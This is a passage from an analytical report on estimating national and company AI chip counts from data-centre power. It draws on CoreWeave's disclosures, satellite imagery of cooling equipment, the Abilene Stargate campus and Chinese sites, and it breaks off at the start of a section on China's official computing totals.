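Cloud menus and supercomputer lists miss most private clusters, but every cluster needs electricity. Many data-centre companies publish their capacity in megawatts even when they keep their chip counts secret. For a site that publishes neither, analysts first have to estimate the power from outside, for example with satellite images. They then convert power to chips as follows:

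**IT power = facility power ÷ overhead ratio**

**chips = IT power ÷ IT watts per installed chip**

**H100e = chips × H100e per chip**

IT power feeds the servers, storage and network equipment, while facility power also covers cooling and electrical losses. Suppose a facility draws 100 MW, has an overhead ratio of 1.15 and contains only H100s, at 1,472 W of IT power each. Its IT power is 100 ÷ 1.15 = 87 MW, which is enough for about 59,000 chips. If it contained B200s instead, at 2,080 W each, it would have about 42,000 chips, equal to about 106,000 H100e.

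Engineers call the overhead ratio power usage effectiveness, or PUE. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts it at 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 for older ones. AI sites tend to be new and efficient. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimated an average PUE of 1.45 for all American data centres in 2024 but only 1.145 for those serving AI equipment. Using the national average for an AI site would make the chip count 21% too low.

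Using the wrong wattage per chip causes a bigger error. An H100's rated power is 700 W, but dividing a site's IT power by 700 would give more than twice as many chips as the site can run. Each chip's share of the ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards in its server brings the total to 1,275 W. Storage, switches and other equipment outside the server add about 14%, for a total of 1,454 W.

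A published "100 MW" may also be more than the site draws. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* points out that developers often request a larger grid connection than they need at first and then fill the building gradually. Smith and colleagues think American data centres draw, on average, around half of their contracted grid capacity. Requests for new connections are an even worse guide to power use. In Texas, the queue of large electricity users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, although the state's record demand is 85 GW.

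Annual electricity use measures energy, not power. A site that uses 438 GWh a year draws 50 MW on average, but it could be a 50 MW site running at full load or a 100 MW site running at half load with twice as many chips.

### CoreWeave's fleet

The neocloud CoreWeave is useful for calibrating the conversion because it has published both its power capacity and its chip counts. These year-end figures come from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating who owns AI chips:

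| | Chips | Power (MW) | Watts per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 17,000 | 10 | 588 |
| End of 2023 | 53,000 | 70 | 1,321 |
| End of 2024 | 250,000 | 360 | 1,440 |
| Added during 2024 | 197,000 | 290 | 1,472 |

Watts per chip also help identify the type of chip. CoreWeave's 2022 fleet averaged 588 W per chip, so it can't have consisted mainly of H100s, and CoreWeave did have many smaller cards then. Nearly everything it added in 2024 was an H100 or H200. These have the same rated power, so Epoch AI uses 1,472 W for both, which is within 2% of the 1,454 W calculated from the server's specifications.

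Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave reports IT power, as companies of this kind usually do. The numbers support that assumption. If the 290 MW were facility power and the overhead ratio were 1.15, each chip would have 1,280 W of IT power. The server alone can use 1,275 W per chip, which would leave almost nothing for storage and the network.

In 2025 CoreWeave published its power capacity but not its chip count. Capacity rose from 360 to 850 MW, with more than half of the increase in the last quarter. To estimate which chips used the extra 490 MW, Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix as Nvidia's customers outside China. It also assumed that the delay between purchase and installation shrank from three months to about five weeks over the year.

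For the newer chips, it used 2,080 W per B200 and 2,258 W per B300. Both figures are for Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where a B200 is rated at 1,200 W, compared with 1,000 W in an ordinary server.

The result was about 247,000 new chips, or roughly 531,000 H100e. Adding the 250,000 older chips, at one H100e each, gives 497,000 chips and 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The 90% interval is 758,000 to 805,000 H100e.

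That interval is probably too narrow, because it doesn't account for the chance that CoreWeave's mix of chips differed from other customers'. If the whole 490 MW had gone to B200s, they would provide about 595,000 H100e and bring the fleet to 845,000. CoreWeave was already renting out Blackwell racks in February 2025, so its chips could well have been newer than average.

Epoch AI checked the CoreWeave total against the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs chips for OpenAI. It estimated that Abilene had about 510,000 H100e on 590 MW of IT power in March 2026, or 864 H100e per MW. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 MW would power 734,000 H100e, 6% below the main estimate.

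Abilene's 864 H100e per MW is only weak support for CoreWeave's similar average of 919, because the two have different mixes of chips. Abilene uses Blackwells, which at 2,080 W each should provide about 1,215 H100e per MW. CoreWeave's average is below that only because it still has so many H100s. For the 490 MW CoreWeave added in 2025, Abilene's ratio gives 423,000 H100e, which is 20% below Epoch AI's 531,000. Abilene's ratio may be low because some of its capacity wasn't yet in use. But if working sites need more power per chip than the rack specifications suggest, the CoreWeave estimate is too high.

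The other check uses revenue. Epoch AI assumed that H100s and H200s rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, with 80% utilisation of the installed chips. This implies revenue of $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. But most of the money comes from chips that CoreWeave had already disclosed:

**250,000 chips × $2 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ $3.5 billion**

The chips that CoreWeave added in the last quarter had run for only about six weeks on average by the end of the year, so they account for roughly 7% of the modelled revenue. An error of a fifth in their estimated number would change the total modelled revenue by less than 2%. The check therefore supports the assumed prices and utilisation more than it supports the count of new chips.

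CoreWeave also owned chips that were waiting for power at the end of the year, which a count from power misses. Including them raises Epoch AI's estimate to 520,000 chips, or 852,000 H100e. (It puts the addition at 79,000 chips, but its total rises by only 23,000, so the 79,000 is probably in H100e.)

### Why a gigawatt is not a fixed amount of compute

A megawatt of IT power provides nearly three times as much compute with B200s as with Huawei's Ascend 910Cs:

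| Chip | IT watts per chip | Chips per MW | H100e per chip | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,472 | 679 | 1.00 | 680 |
| Nvidia B200 in a 72-chip rack | 2,080 | 481 | 2.53 | 1,215 |
| Google TPUv7 | about 1,700 | 588 | 2.33 | 1,370 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,800 | 556 | 0.77 | 430 |

The 910C's wattage comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, which puts a CloudMatrix 384 system at 599,821 W, or 1,562 W per chip. The table adds 15% for other IT equipment, in line with ChinaTalk's allowance for ordinary processors and storage. Without that addition, the 910C would provide about 490 H100e per MW, still well below the H100's figure.

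A gigawatt of H100s is therefore about 680,000 H100e, a gigawatt of B200s about 1.2 million and a gigawatt of 910Cs about 430,000. The conversion ratio also changes over time. The IEA estimates that the performance per watt of leading AI chips has improved by 30% to 40% a year over the past decade, though the gains are slowing. Applying an old ratio to a new data centre would therefore undercount its compute, and the reverse would overcount it.

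China's H20s do much worse on this measure. If each needs as much supporting equipment as an H100, it draws about 1,170 W with that equipment included. A megawatt of H20s would then provide only about 130 H100e, although it would have the memory bandwidth of about 1,020 H100s.

ChinaTalk compared the countries by filling an imaginary 400 MW data centre with different hardware. Dividing by an overhead ratio of 1.11 leaves 360 MW of IT power. Ordinary processors and storage use 48 MW of that, leaving 312 MW for AI systems. The last column below is ChinaTalk's estimate of usable 16-bit speed in petaflops. The H100e figures use the per-system values given earlier.

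| Hardware | Power per system | Systems that fit | H100e | Usable 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia 72-chip racks | 145,000 W | 2,154 | 392,000 | 248,000 |
| Servers with eight H200s | 10,580 W | 29,523 | 236,000 | 227,000 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 599,821 W | 520 | 153,000 | 128,000 |

The site with Nvidia's racks has 2.6 times the compute of the Huawei site in H100e, but only 1.9 times by ChinaTalk's measure. ChinaTalk assumed that chips perform 200 operations for each byte they read from memory. At that rate, memory limits the Nvidia racks to 64% of their 16-bit peak and the Huawei systems to 85%. Most of the arithmetic in large training runs performs more operations per byte than this, so 2.6 is probably the better ratio for training. The two measures differ even more for H200s, which come within 9% of the newer Nvidia racks by ChinaTalk's measure but fall 40% short in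 H100e.

These ratios make it risky to compare American and Chinese compute by power capacity. The IEA estimates that data centres had 39 GW of IT capacity in the United States in 2025 and 19 GW in China, a ratio of about two to one. If both countries devoted the same share of that capacity to AI, and the American chips were all B200s and the Chinese chips all 910Cs, the United States would have nearly six times as much AI compute. Neither country's chips are that uniform, but power capacity does understate the American lead. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, puts China at 11.5% of world AI compute by power but only about 5% in H100e.

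Some Chinese capacity may also contain few chips. ChinaTalk reports that many data centres in China are idle because they lack advanced chips and demand for AI hasn't yet caught up. The IEA mentions that senior Chinese officials have warned against building too many. Converting all this capacity at 430 H100e per MW would count chips that nobody has installed.

Power works better for comparing places that buy similar hardware, which is one reason Europe 2031 compares Europe with the United States in gigawatts. It projects about 2 GW of AI capacity in Europe by the end of 2026. If that is IT power, it would equal 1.4 million H100e using only H100s or 2.4 million using only B200s.

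### Starting from national electricity use

An analyst can also start with the electricity that all of a country's data centres use and estimate how much goes to AI. The IEA gives these figures, with Hong Kong included in China:

| | United States | China | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, 2025 (TWh) | 224 | 117 | 485 |
| Of which IT equipment (TWh) | 173 | 80 | 352 |
| Overhead ratio, 2025 | 1.30 | 1.47 | 1.38 |
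| Installed facility capacity, 2025 (GW) | 52 | 28 | 114 |
| Average draw as a share of capacity | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| Projected electricity use, 2030 (TWh) | 426 | 277 | 945 |

These totals include email, video, banking and everything else that data centres do. The IEA separately projects that AI-focused data centres, meaning those with large numbers of AI chips, will use about 465 TWh worldwide in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That puts their 2025 use at no more than about 155 TWh, or a little under a third of the total. It can be turned into a chip count as follows:

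1. Spread over 8,760 hours, 155 TWh is an average of 17.7 GW of facility power.
2. Dividing by 1.13, the IEA's overhead ratio for hyperscale sites, gives 15.7 GW of IT power.
3. If sites draw 52% of their capacity on average, the IEA's figure for hyperscale sites, they have about 30 GW of installed IT capacity. If AI sites draw 80%, they have about 20 GW.
4. At the H100's 680 H100e per MW, that is about 20 million or 13 million H100e.

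Chip sales suggest that only about 10 million H100e were running in mid-2025, allowing three months for installation. The electricity estimate is probably higher because AI-focused sites also contain ordinary servers, and some of their chips are older and less efficient than the H100. The 155 TWh is also an upper limit. Still, changing only the assumed load moved the electricity estimate by 7 million H100e.

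The load is so uncertain because it depends on what the chips are doing. Smith and colleagues model a server's average power like this:

**average power = power while working × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)**

They define utilisation as a server's average computing intensity over the year, as a share of its maximum. They assume 80% for training and, by 2030, 20% for inference, which is lower because operators need enough servers for the busiest hours. In their main scenario, an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. If a working server drew its full rated power, the average would be 84% of rated power for training but only 36% for inference. The same number of chips could therefore use more than twice as much electricity in a country that uses them for training as in one that uses them for inference.

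Good measurements of these inputs are scarce. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle power might reach 50% of rated power in commercial AI data centres, because operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a chip company supported the 20% figure. Raising both idle power and inference utilisation to 30% increases projected American electricity use in 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh without adding any servers. Electricity use by AI servers rises by about 29%, so an analyst who saw the higher figure but kept the original assumptions would overestimate the number of AI servers by about 29%.

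In the main scenario, Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and will use 11.8% in 2030. Their full range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh. AI servers account for 55% of the central estimate for 2030, or 357 TWh. That share isn't directly comparable with the IEA's 49% for the world in 2030, because the IEA counts everything inside AI-focused data centres, including cooling, while the American figure covers only AI servers, wherever they are.

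The two organisations nearly agree about the United States in 2024, which the IEA puts at 183 TWh. For 2030, the American laboratory's estimate is 52% higher than the IEA's. Smith and colleagues attributed the gap to different assumptions about future server and chip shipments. They were comparing their forecast with the IEA's previous one, which was almost the same as its current one for the United States.

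Their agreement on 2024 is weak evidence because both estimates rely on shipment data from the market research firms IDC and Omdia. Both multiply the number of servers by the power each is thought to use, rather than adding up electricity-meter readings. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* describes near-term projections of server shipments as the key input to its model. IDC estimates the number of AI chips partly by dividing sales revenue by average prices. A chip count calculated from these electricity figures therefore mostly reproduces the shipment estimates that went into them, along with any errors in prices or power use.

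Dividing the total among countries adds more errors. The IEA splits world capacity among regions using IDC's market data, then divides it further using data-centre revenues, project databases and a 2016 World Bank index of digital adoption. For a small country, the result can be closer to a share of a regional total than a measurement. China's share presumably leaves out smuggled chips, as Nvidia's accounts do. Smith and colleagues assign all of the world's custom AI chips, including Google's TPUs, to the United States, although Google also rents out TPUs in the Netherlands and Taiwan.

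The "chips" in forecasts may also not be real products. IDC expresses future high-end GPUs as B300-equivalents, based on the amount of silicon they contain. Multiplying those units by a B300's 2.5 H100e would miss any improvement in later chips. IDC's estimates of 2030 shipments have fallen by as much as half between editions, while its revenue forecasts have risen, because it now expects fewer but more powerful chips. Some governments now require operators to report measured electricity use. This would be a more independent check on chip sales, but only if operators separated AI from everything else.

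## Finding and sizing data centres

Analysts can also build a national total one data centre at a time. They look for AI sites, estimate the compute at each, add up the results and then allow for the sites they haven't found:

**located compute = compute at known sites ÷ share of the country's compute that known sites hold**

Epoch AI maintains a public database of data centres, which began as the Frontier Data Centers hub. In early December 2026 it covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

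### From satellite images to megawatts

The search for data centres usually starts with news, company announcements, commercial databases or social media posts. For example, Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Its analysts searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and found several large buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. They find other sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across in Ohio while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre nearby.

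From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, except that it has cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. In China the substation is often inside its own building, but the cables leaving it are still visible. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are too coarse to show this equipment, but they are frequent enough to show when the land was cleared and the roofs went on. To count fans, analysts need images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

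The fans are useful because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so operators have to install cooling to match. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

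The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, every 3 gallons a minute remove 4,396 W of heat:

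**144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW**

The two results differ by less than 1%, but both are estimates of cooling capacity, which is higher than IT power. Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at Google's sites. Cooling capacity should fall between IT power and peak facility power, so the building's IT power is probably between 175 and 210 MW. It could be less if some of the towers are spares.

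A cooling unit's actual capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had other evidence of a site's power, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the values from that evidence, but the analysts had used those same values to tune the model. They think 80% of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

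Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model can't measure them, although each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

Air-quality permits can help estimate a data centre's peak power demand. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so operators usually need a permit that states the number of generators they will install and the capacity of each. When operators install enough generators to run the whole site, as many do, the total capacity indicates the site's peak demand. This method is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than they need to run at full power.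 Local governments also differ in what they publish, especially outside the United States.

### Abilene, building by building

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings cooled by rows of chillers with 24 fans each. Epoch AI used six sources to estimate the facility power of one building, including company statements, its own cooling model and a calculation from the number of chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Crusoe, the company developing the campus, had reported 103 MW of IT power per building, or 824 MW for all eight. At the same ratio of facility to IT power, the lowest and highest estimates would give about 780 and 1,060 MW of IT power for the campus.

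It was harder to tell when each building started work. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives this timeline:

| Date | Main evidence | Buildings operating | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Crusoe announced that the first phase was live; the second building still had construction vehicles around it | 1 | 103 | 127,000 |
| December 2025 | Completion date in a regulatory filing | 2 | 206 | 255,000 |
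| May 2026 | Two more buildings had looked finished in March | 4 | 412 | 509,000 |
| September 2026 | Oracle's statement to investors | 6 | 618 | 764,000 |
| November 2026 | Extrapolation from the speed of earlier buildings | 8 | 824 | 1,019,000 |

In September 2026 Oracle said that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totalling 618 MW, which is exactly six times 103 MW. The match is good evidence for the number of buildings, but it provides little evidence about the cooling model, because the 103 MW came from Crusoe. Oracle's total is also evidence against the highest of the six sources' estimates, which would imply about 800 MW for six buildings.

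Images can make a data centre seem to open earlier than it did. At the Abilene campus, the third and fourth buildings looked complete on 24 March 2026, but a month later Oracle said that 200 MW was operating there, which is only two buildings' worth. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the campus had about 510,000 H100 equivalents in March, but it now estimates 255,000 for that month.

The timeline also explains why Abilene seemed to provide only 864 H100e per MW when Epoch AI used it to check the estimate of CoreWeave's fleet. That ratio was based on 590 MW of IT power, but 590 MW is almost exactly the facility power of four buildings (4 × 147 = 588). The buildings' IT power is only 412 MW, so the campus provides about 1,240 H100e per MW, close to the 1,215 calculated from Nvidia's rack specifications. Abilene therefore gives no reason to think the CoreWeave estimate is too high.

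### How much the site list misses

Errors in the estimates for individual sites partly cancel when analysts add many sites together. If the 99 sites were equally large and their errors independent, the total would probably be within about 5% of the truth. Mistakes shared across the estimates, such as a wrong overhead ratio, wouldn't cancel.

Missing sites are a far bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. An analyst would have to multiply the compute at known sites by 2.2 to get the world total, or by anything from 1.3 to 3.3 across that interval. Epoch AI estimates coverage by comparing the sites with chip sales, so the scaled-up total would only reproduce the sales estimate.

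The database is also a poor guide to national shares. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make the coverage more balanced, but most of the sites are still American. The database also leaves out nearly all data centres that opened before 2024, and it can easily miss sites below 100 MW.

Even the largest sites change quickly. A version of the database with 96 sites put the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,112,000 H100e, while the version with 99 sites put it at 1,475,000.

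### Shares from an older list of clusters

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, relied on documents instead of images. They looked for every single-campus cluster that, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading cluster. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "GPU cluster", covering 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows, and also searched by country. A language model then extracted the names and chip counts of possible clusters from more than 20,000 web pages. The researchers checked the resulting list of about 2,500 candidates by hand. They added machines from the Top500 list and other compilations, and two Chinese-speaking analysts searched separately for sites in China.

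The full dataset had 825 entries, but the researchers removed planned systems, likely duplicates and other doubtful cases, which left 470. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total 16-bit performance of these 470 entries, and China had about 15%. Bianchini and colleagues used these shares in place of the Top500's.

The gap is wider in H100e. The American clusters total 850,000 H100e and the Chinese ones 110,000, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1 instead of 5 to 1 (the paper says "almost 9 times"). At 16 bits, the Chinese clusters match about 190,000 H100s. Their total is probably lower in H100e because many of their chips run no faster at 8 bits than at 16.

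Pilz and colleagues estimated that they had found only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Their coverage was also very uneven:

| Chips or owner | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 8–16% |
| Google TPUs | Under 4% |
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | Under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20 | 0% |
| Meta's H100s | 43% |
| Google's H100s | 5% |
| ByteDance's Hopper chips | 3% |
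| Tencent's Hopper chips | 0% |

The researchers found no more than 37% of any chip type because companies have different reasons to disclose their clusters. Nvidia's customers may want publicity for a new cluster, while Google, which in those years used TPUs only in its own data centres, had less to gain from announcing its clusters. Governments and universities are more open than companies, so the list probably overstates the share of computing power held by countries where they own most of the clusters.

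Low coverage wouldn't distort national shares if it were equally low everywhere. When it differs, the analyst should divide each country's compute by its own coverage before calculating the shares. The next table applies this to the published shares of 75% and 15%, using the low and high ends of the estimated coverage:

| Coverage in China | Coverage elsewhere | Corrected US share | Corrected Chinese share |
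|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 75% | 15% |
| 10% | 20% | 65% | 26% |
| 20% | 10% | 81% | 8% |

China's true share could therefore have been anywhere from 8% to 26%. Judging by an IDC estimate of China's total 16-bit performance, Pilz and colleagues covered 10% of it in 2023 and 20% in 2024. Their global coverage was similar, which supports the published shares. But this check depends on the accuracy of IDC's figure, which also includes chips in systems too small for the dataset. Missing TPUs would also make the American share too low, and missing H20s would do the same to the Chinese share.

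Because the list has so few clusters, one announcement can change a country's measured share. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had 200,000 chips, almost a quarter of the American total. If xAI had kept it secret, the measured US share would have been about 70%. China's share appeared to reach 40% in early 2022 and then fall, but the researchers aren't sure whether that really happened.

Outsiders can't easily check the Chinese entries. To protect its sources, Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese systems and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, according to its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), which describes the current version of the dataset. Pilz and colleagues note that information had been removed from Chinese websites cited in public reports, or the pages had been replaced with malware.

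### Picking out AI sites among 10,000 data centres

A third approach starts with a list of all data centres and tries to identify the ones built for AI. Xie, Bistline and colleagues compiled a worldwide list of 9,946 data centres from public documents for *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (November 2026). They examined 451 candidates more closely and found direct evidence of AI hardware or AI-specific construction at 181. They treated the rest as unresolved, because a site may have AI chips that its operator hasn't disclosed.

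They then trained a model to recognise sites that resemble the confirmed ones. It uses power capacity, power per rack, type of cooling, overhead ratio and size, and the researchers turned its results into simple rules. To test a rule, they calculated its enrichment on companies that the model hadn't seen:

**enrichment = share of confirmed AI sites among those the rule selects ÷ share among all sites tested**

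A rule's enrichment would be 10 if, for example, 2% of the tested sites were confirmed AI sites but 20% of the sites it selected were. The researchers varied the inputs 5,000 times and counted borderline sites in part, so a site that came out as an AI site in 60% of the runs would count as 0.6 of a site.

By this method, 391 sites, or 4% of the total, are AI-oriented, and the United States, China and the United Kingdom have 81% of their capacity. Both figures are for 2030 and include sites that companies have only planned or begun to build. The 2024 figures are much smaller:

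| | 2024 | 2030, with planned sites |
|---|---|---|
| World AI-oriented capacity | 13.8 GW | 48.5 GW |
| United States | 9.2 GW (67%) | 35.3 GW (73%) |
| AI-oriented sites' electricity use | 57 TWh | About 250 TWh |

The United Kingdom ranks third mainly because of its plans, which would raise its AI sites' power use 28-fold. In 2024 the United States, China and South Korea used 80% of the electricity. Four American campuses, including Abilene, account for about a fifth of the world's projected capacity in 2030, so a few cancellations could noticeably change the national shares.

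The Chinese figure for 2030, 2.5 GW, is almost certainly much too low. By ChinaTalk's counts, China had bought about 1.5 million H20s and Huawei had made 650,000 Ascend 910Cs by early 2026. At 1,170 W per H20 and 1,800 W per 910C, these chips alone would need 2.9 GW of IT power if all of them were running. The likely cause is again limited disclosure. The method can only count plans that companies or governments have published, and its criteria for recognising an AI site are based on operators who reveal what they have built. Underestimating China's capacity also makes the estimated American share too high.

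Counting data centres that do both AI and ordinary work can overstate a country's AI capacity. Xie and colleagues include such sites, and their weights don't measure how much of a site's power goes to AI. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, have over 1 GW of capacity but use about 500 MW of it for AI. Counting all of that capacity as AI would roughly double the estimate for those sites.

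### Training sites and inference sites

None of these methods can reliably tell a site that trains models from one that runs them. The two do tend to differ, but many of the differences are invisible from outside:

| | Mainly training | Mainly inference | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Often very large, because one job uses thousands of chips | Any size, because one server or rack can answer requests | Buildings and cooling equipment |
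| Power density | High | High with the newest chips, lower with older ones | Cooling capacity for the size of the building |
| Links between chips | Fast across the whole cluster | Fast within a server or rack, slower beyond it | Nothing |
| Location | Wherever power is plentiful | Preferably near users | The location |
| Daily load | High and steady | Rises and falls with demand | Little without meter readings |

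Power demand and power density distinguish AI sites from ordinary data centres better than floor area does. Most ordinary data centres need only 1–2 MW or less, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026). *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) sets no minimum floor area for a hyperscale site because newer AI buildings can use far more power in the same space.

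A data centre's large size and remote location don't necessarily mean it is for training. TechNode (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, on a site that could eventually draw around a gigawatt. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Smaller sites can also be used for training. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google and OpenAI each spread the training of a large model over several clusters.

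A data centre's power use over the day would help show whether it is training models or running them for users (inference). *Certificates without Electrons* (2026), a study of AI's power demand, describes large-scale training as having "sustained high utilization", unlike ordinary cloud computing. A site whose demand falls every night is probably serving users. However, an operator can fill the quiet hours with training jobs, which makes the load look steady even though much of the work is inference.

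Most AI chips can handle both training and inference, so one site can do both. The main obstacle is the network, because a site built for inference may lack the fast links that large training runs need. Pilz and colleagues estimate that upgrading these links costs about 10–20% as much as the whole system. That is cheap enough for a company to convert an inference site if it needs to train a larger model. A national total split into training and inference sites would therefore describe only current use, which could soon change.

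### Half-empty buildings in China

Chinese sites are harder to size because the published information is often incomplete. Pilz and colleagues found that announcements frequently left out the type or number of chips, or gave a speed without saying whether it was for 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Some reported a single total for a zone with several campuses, and others gave only the number of racks. Counts of sites are easier to find, but they don't include the number of chips. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), for example, lists 14 national supercomputing centres, 633 large data centres and 60 "intelligent computing" centres in 2023.

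Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to follow a large Huawei campus near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, where two of the three zones have enough cooling for AI. To tell whether a building is working, the analysts look for water vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars outside, and the coloured streaks that appear on cooling fans when the blades are turning. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so they didn't count it until May.

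By August 2026 the Horinger campus had an estimated 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e, mostly or entirely from Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put this at 7% of Colossus 2 in early November. The share fell to 5.5% after the later increase at Colossus 2. Horinger has less than 5% of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China, so most of the country's compute must be elsewhere.

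The estimate allows for empty racks. For a building due to open in 2028, it works like this:

**100,000 Ascend 950DTs × 0.505 H100e × 76% of racks occupied ≈ 38,000 H100e**

The 76% occupancy rate is a reported average for the whole Horinger development area, so Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier. The buildings now operating would hold about 107,000 H100e if all their racks were occupied and about 53,000 if only half were, compared with 81,000 at the average rate.

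Images are unlikely to show how full a data centre is, because some of the fans would turn even if the building were half empty. ChinaTalk's reports of idle data centres are also hard to convert into a number, because the racks may be empty or full of chips that nobody is using. Empty racks should reduce an estimate of China's capacity, while unused chips should reduce only an estimate of its utilisation.

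The 160,000 chips planned for DeepSeek's site should not count towards China's total until they arrive. They would provide about 81,000 H100e, roughly as much as Horinger has now, but they equal half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. According to TechNode, the schedule depends on Huawei's production.

### Counting plans as capacity

Mixing planned and operating sites can produce absurd rankings. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, by TRG Datacenters, ranked the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million H100e, Saudi Arabia third with 7.2 million and China seventh with 400,000. The figure for the Emirates was higher than the 20 million H100e that the main sellers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

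The company had added up 746 entries from Epoch AI's cluster dataset without removing those marked as planned. A few of Epoch AI's planned entries account for most of the leading totals:

| Country | Total in the ranking (million H100e) | Largest planned entries (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 | Rumoured Meta campus, 20; Meta site in Louisiana, 5.1; Abilene expansion, 5.1 |
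| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | Abu Dhabi campus, 20; Stargate UAE, 2.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | Two phases at Neom, 5.6; Humain, 1.5 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | A 3 GW site, 5.1 |

Planned entries make up about 97% of the Emirati total and 99% of the Saudi total. Some of the Emirati capacity also appears twice, because Stargate UAE is part of the larger Abu Dhabi campus. Half of the American total comes from the rumoured Meta campus, which Epoch AI rated "Unlikely".

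The H100e values also rely on guesses about future chips. Epoch AI converted the Abu Dhabi campus's 5 GW into 20 million H100e by assuming the efficiency of hardware available in 2030. That is 4,000 H100e per MW, more than three times the figure for B200s. When Pilz and colleagues counted only operating clusters, China was second with 15%, and all countries other than the United States and China together had the remaining 10%.

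Plans can still be useful if analysts keep them separate and give each one a date. Epoch AI's newer database includes a future site only if construction has begun and the project has a good chance of being finished, which limits most of its projections to the next two or three years. Even these projections can depend heavily on which chips analysts assume a site will use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the campus's power will grow by two-thirds by late 2028, from 237 to 395 MW, while its compute will increase 4.5-fold, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e.

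Two of the planned entries turned out very differently. The older dataset projected that Abilene would reach 5.1 million H100e in 2027. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had pulled out of the expansion, and the current projection for the campus stops at about 1 million. Colossus 2 was listed at 1.4 million H100e for 2026 and had slightly more than that by early December.

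## Official national totals and reporting duties

A government can ask operators about their data centres, while analysts have to guess how many they have missed. China's government publishes a national total for AI computing, which it calls "intelligent computing power". The total measures operations on 16-bit numbers in exaflops (EFLOPS), where one exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second.

### China's series

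China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced a national total of 788 EFLOPS for the end of June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). Five days later, the head of the National Data Administration (NDA), a newer agency for data policy, gave almost the same number, 780,000 petaflops (780 EFLOPS), according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025).

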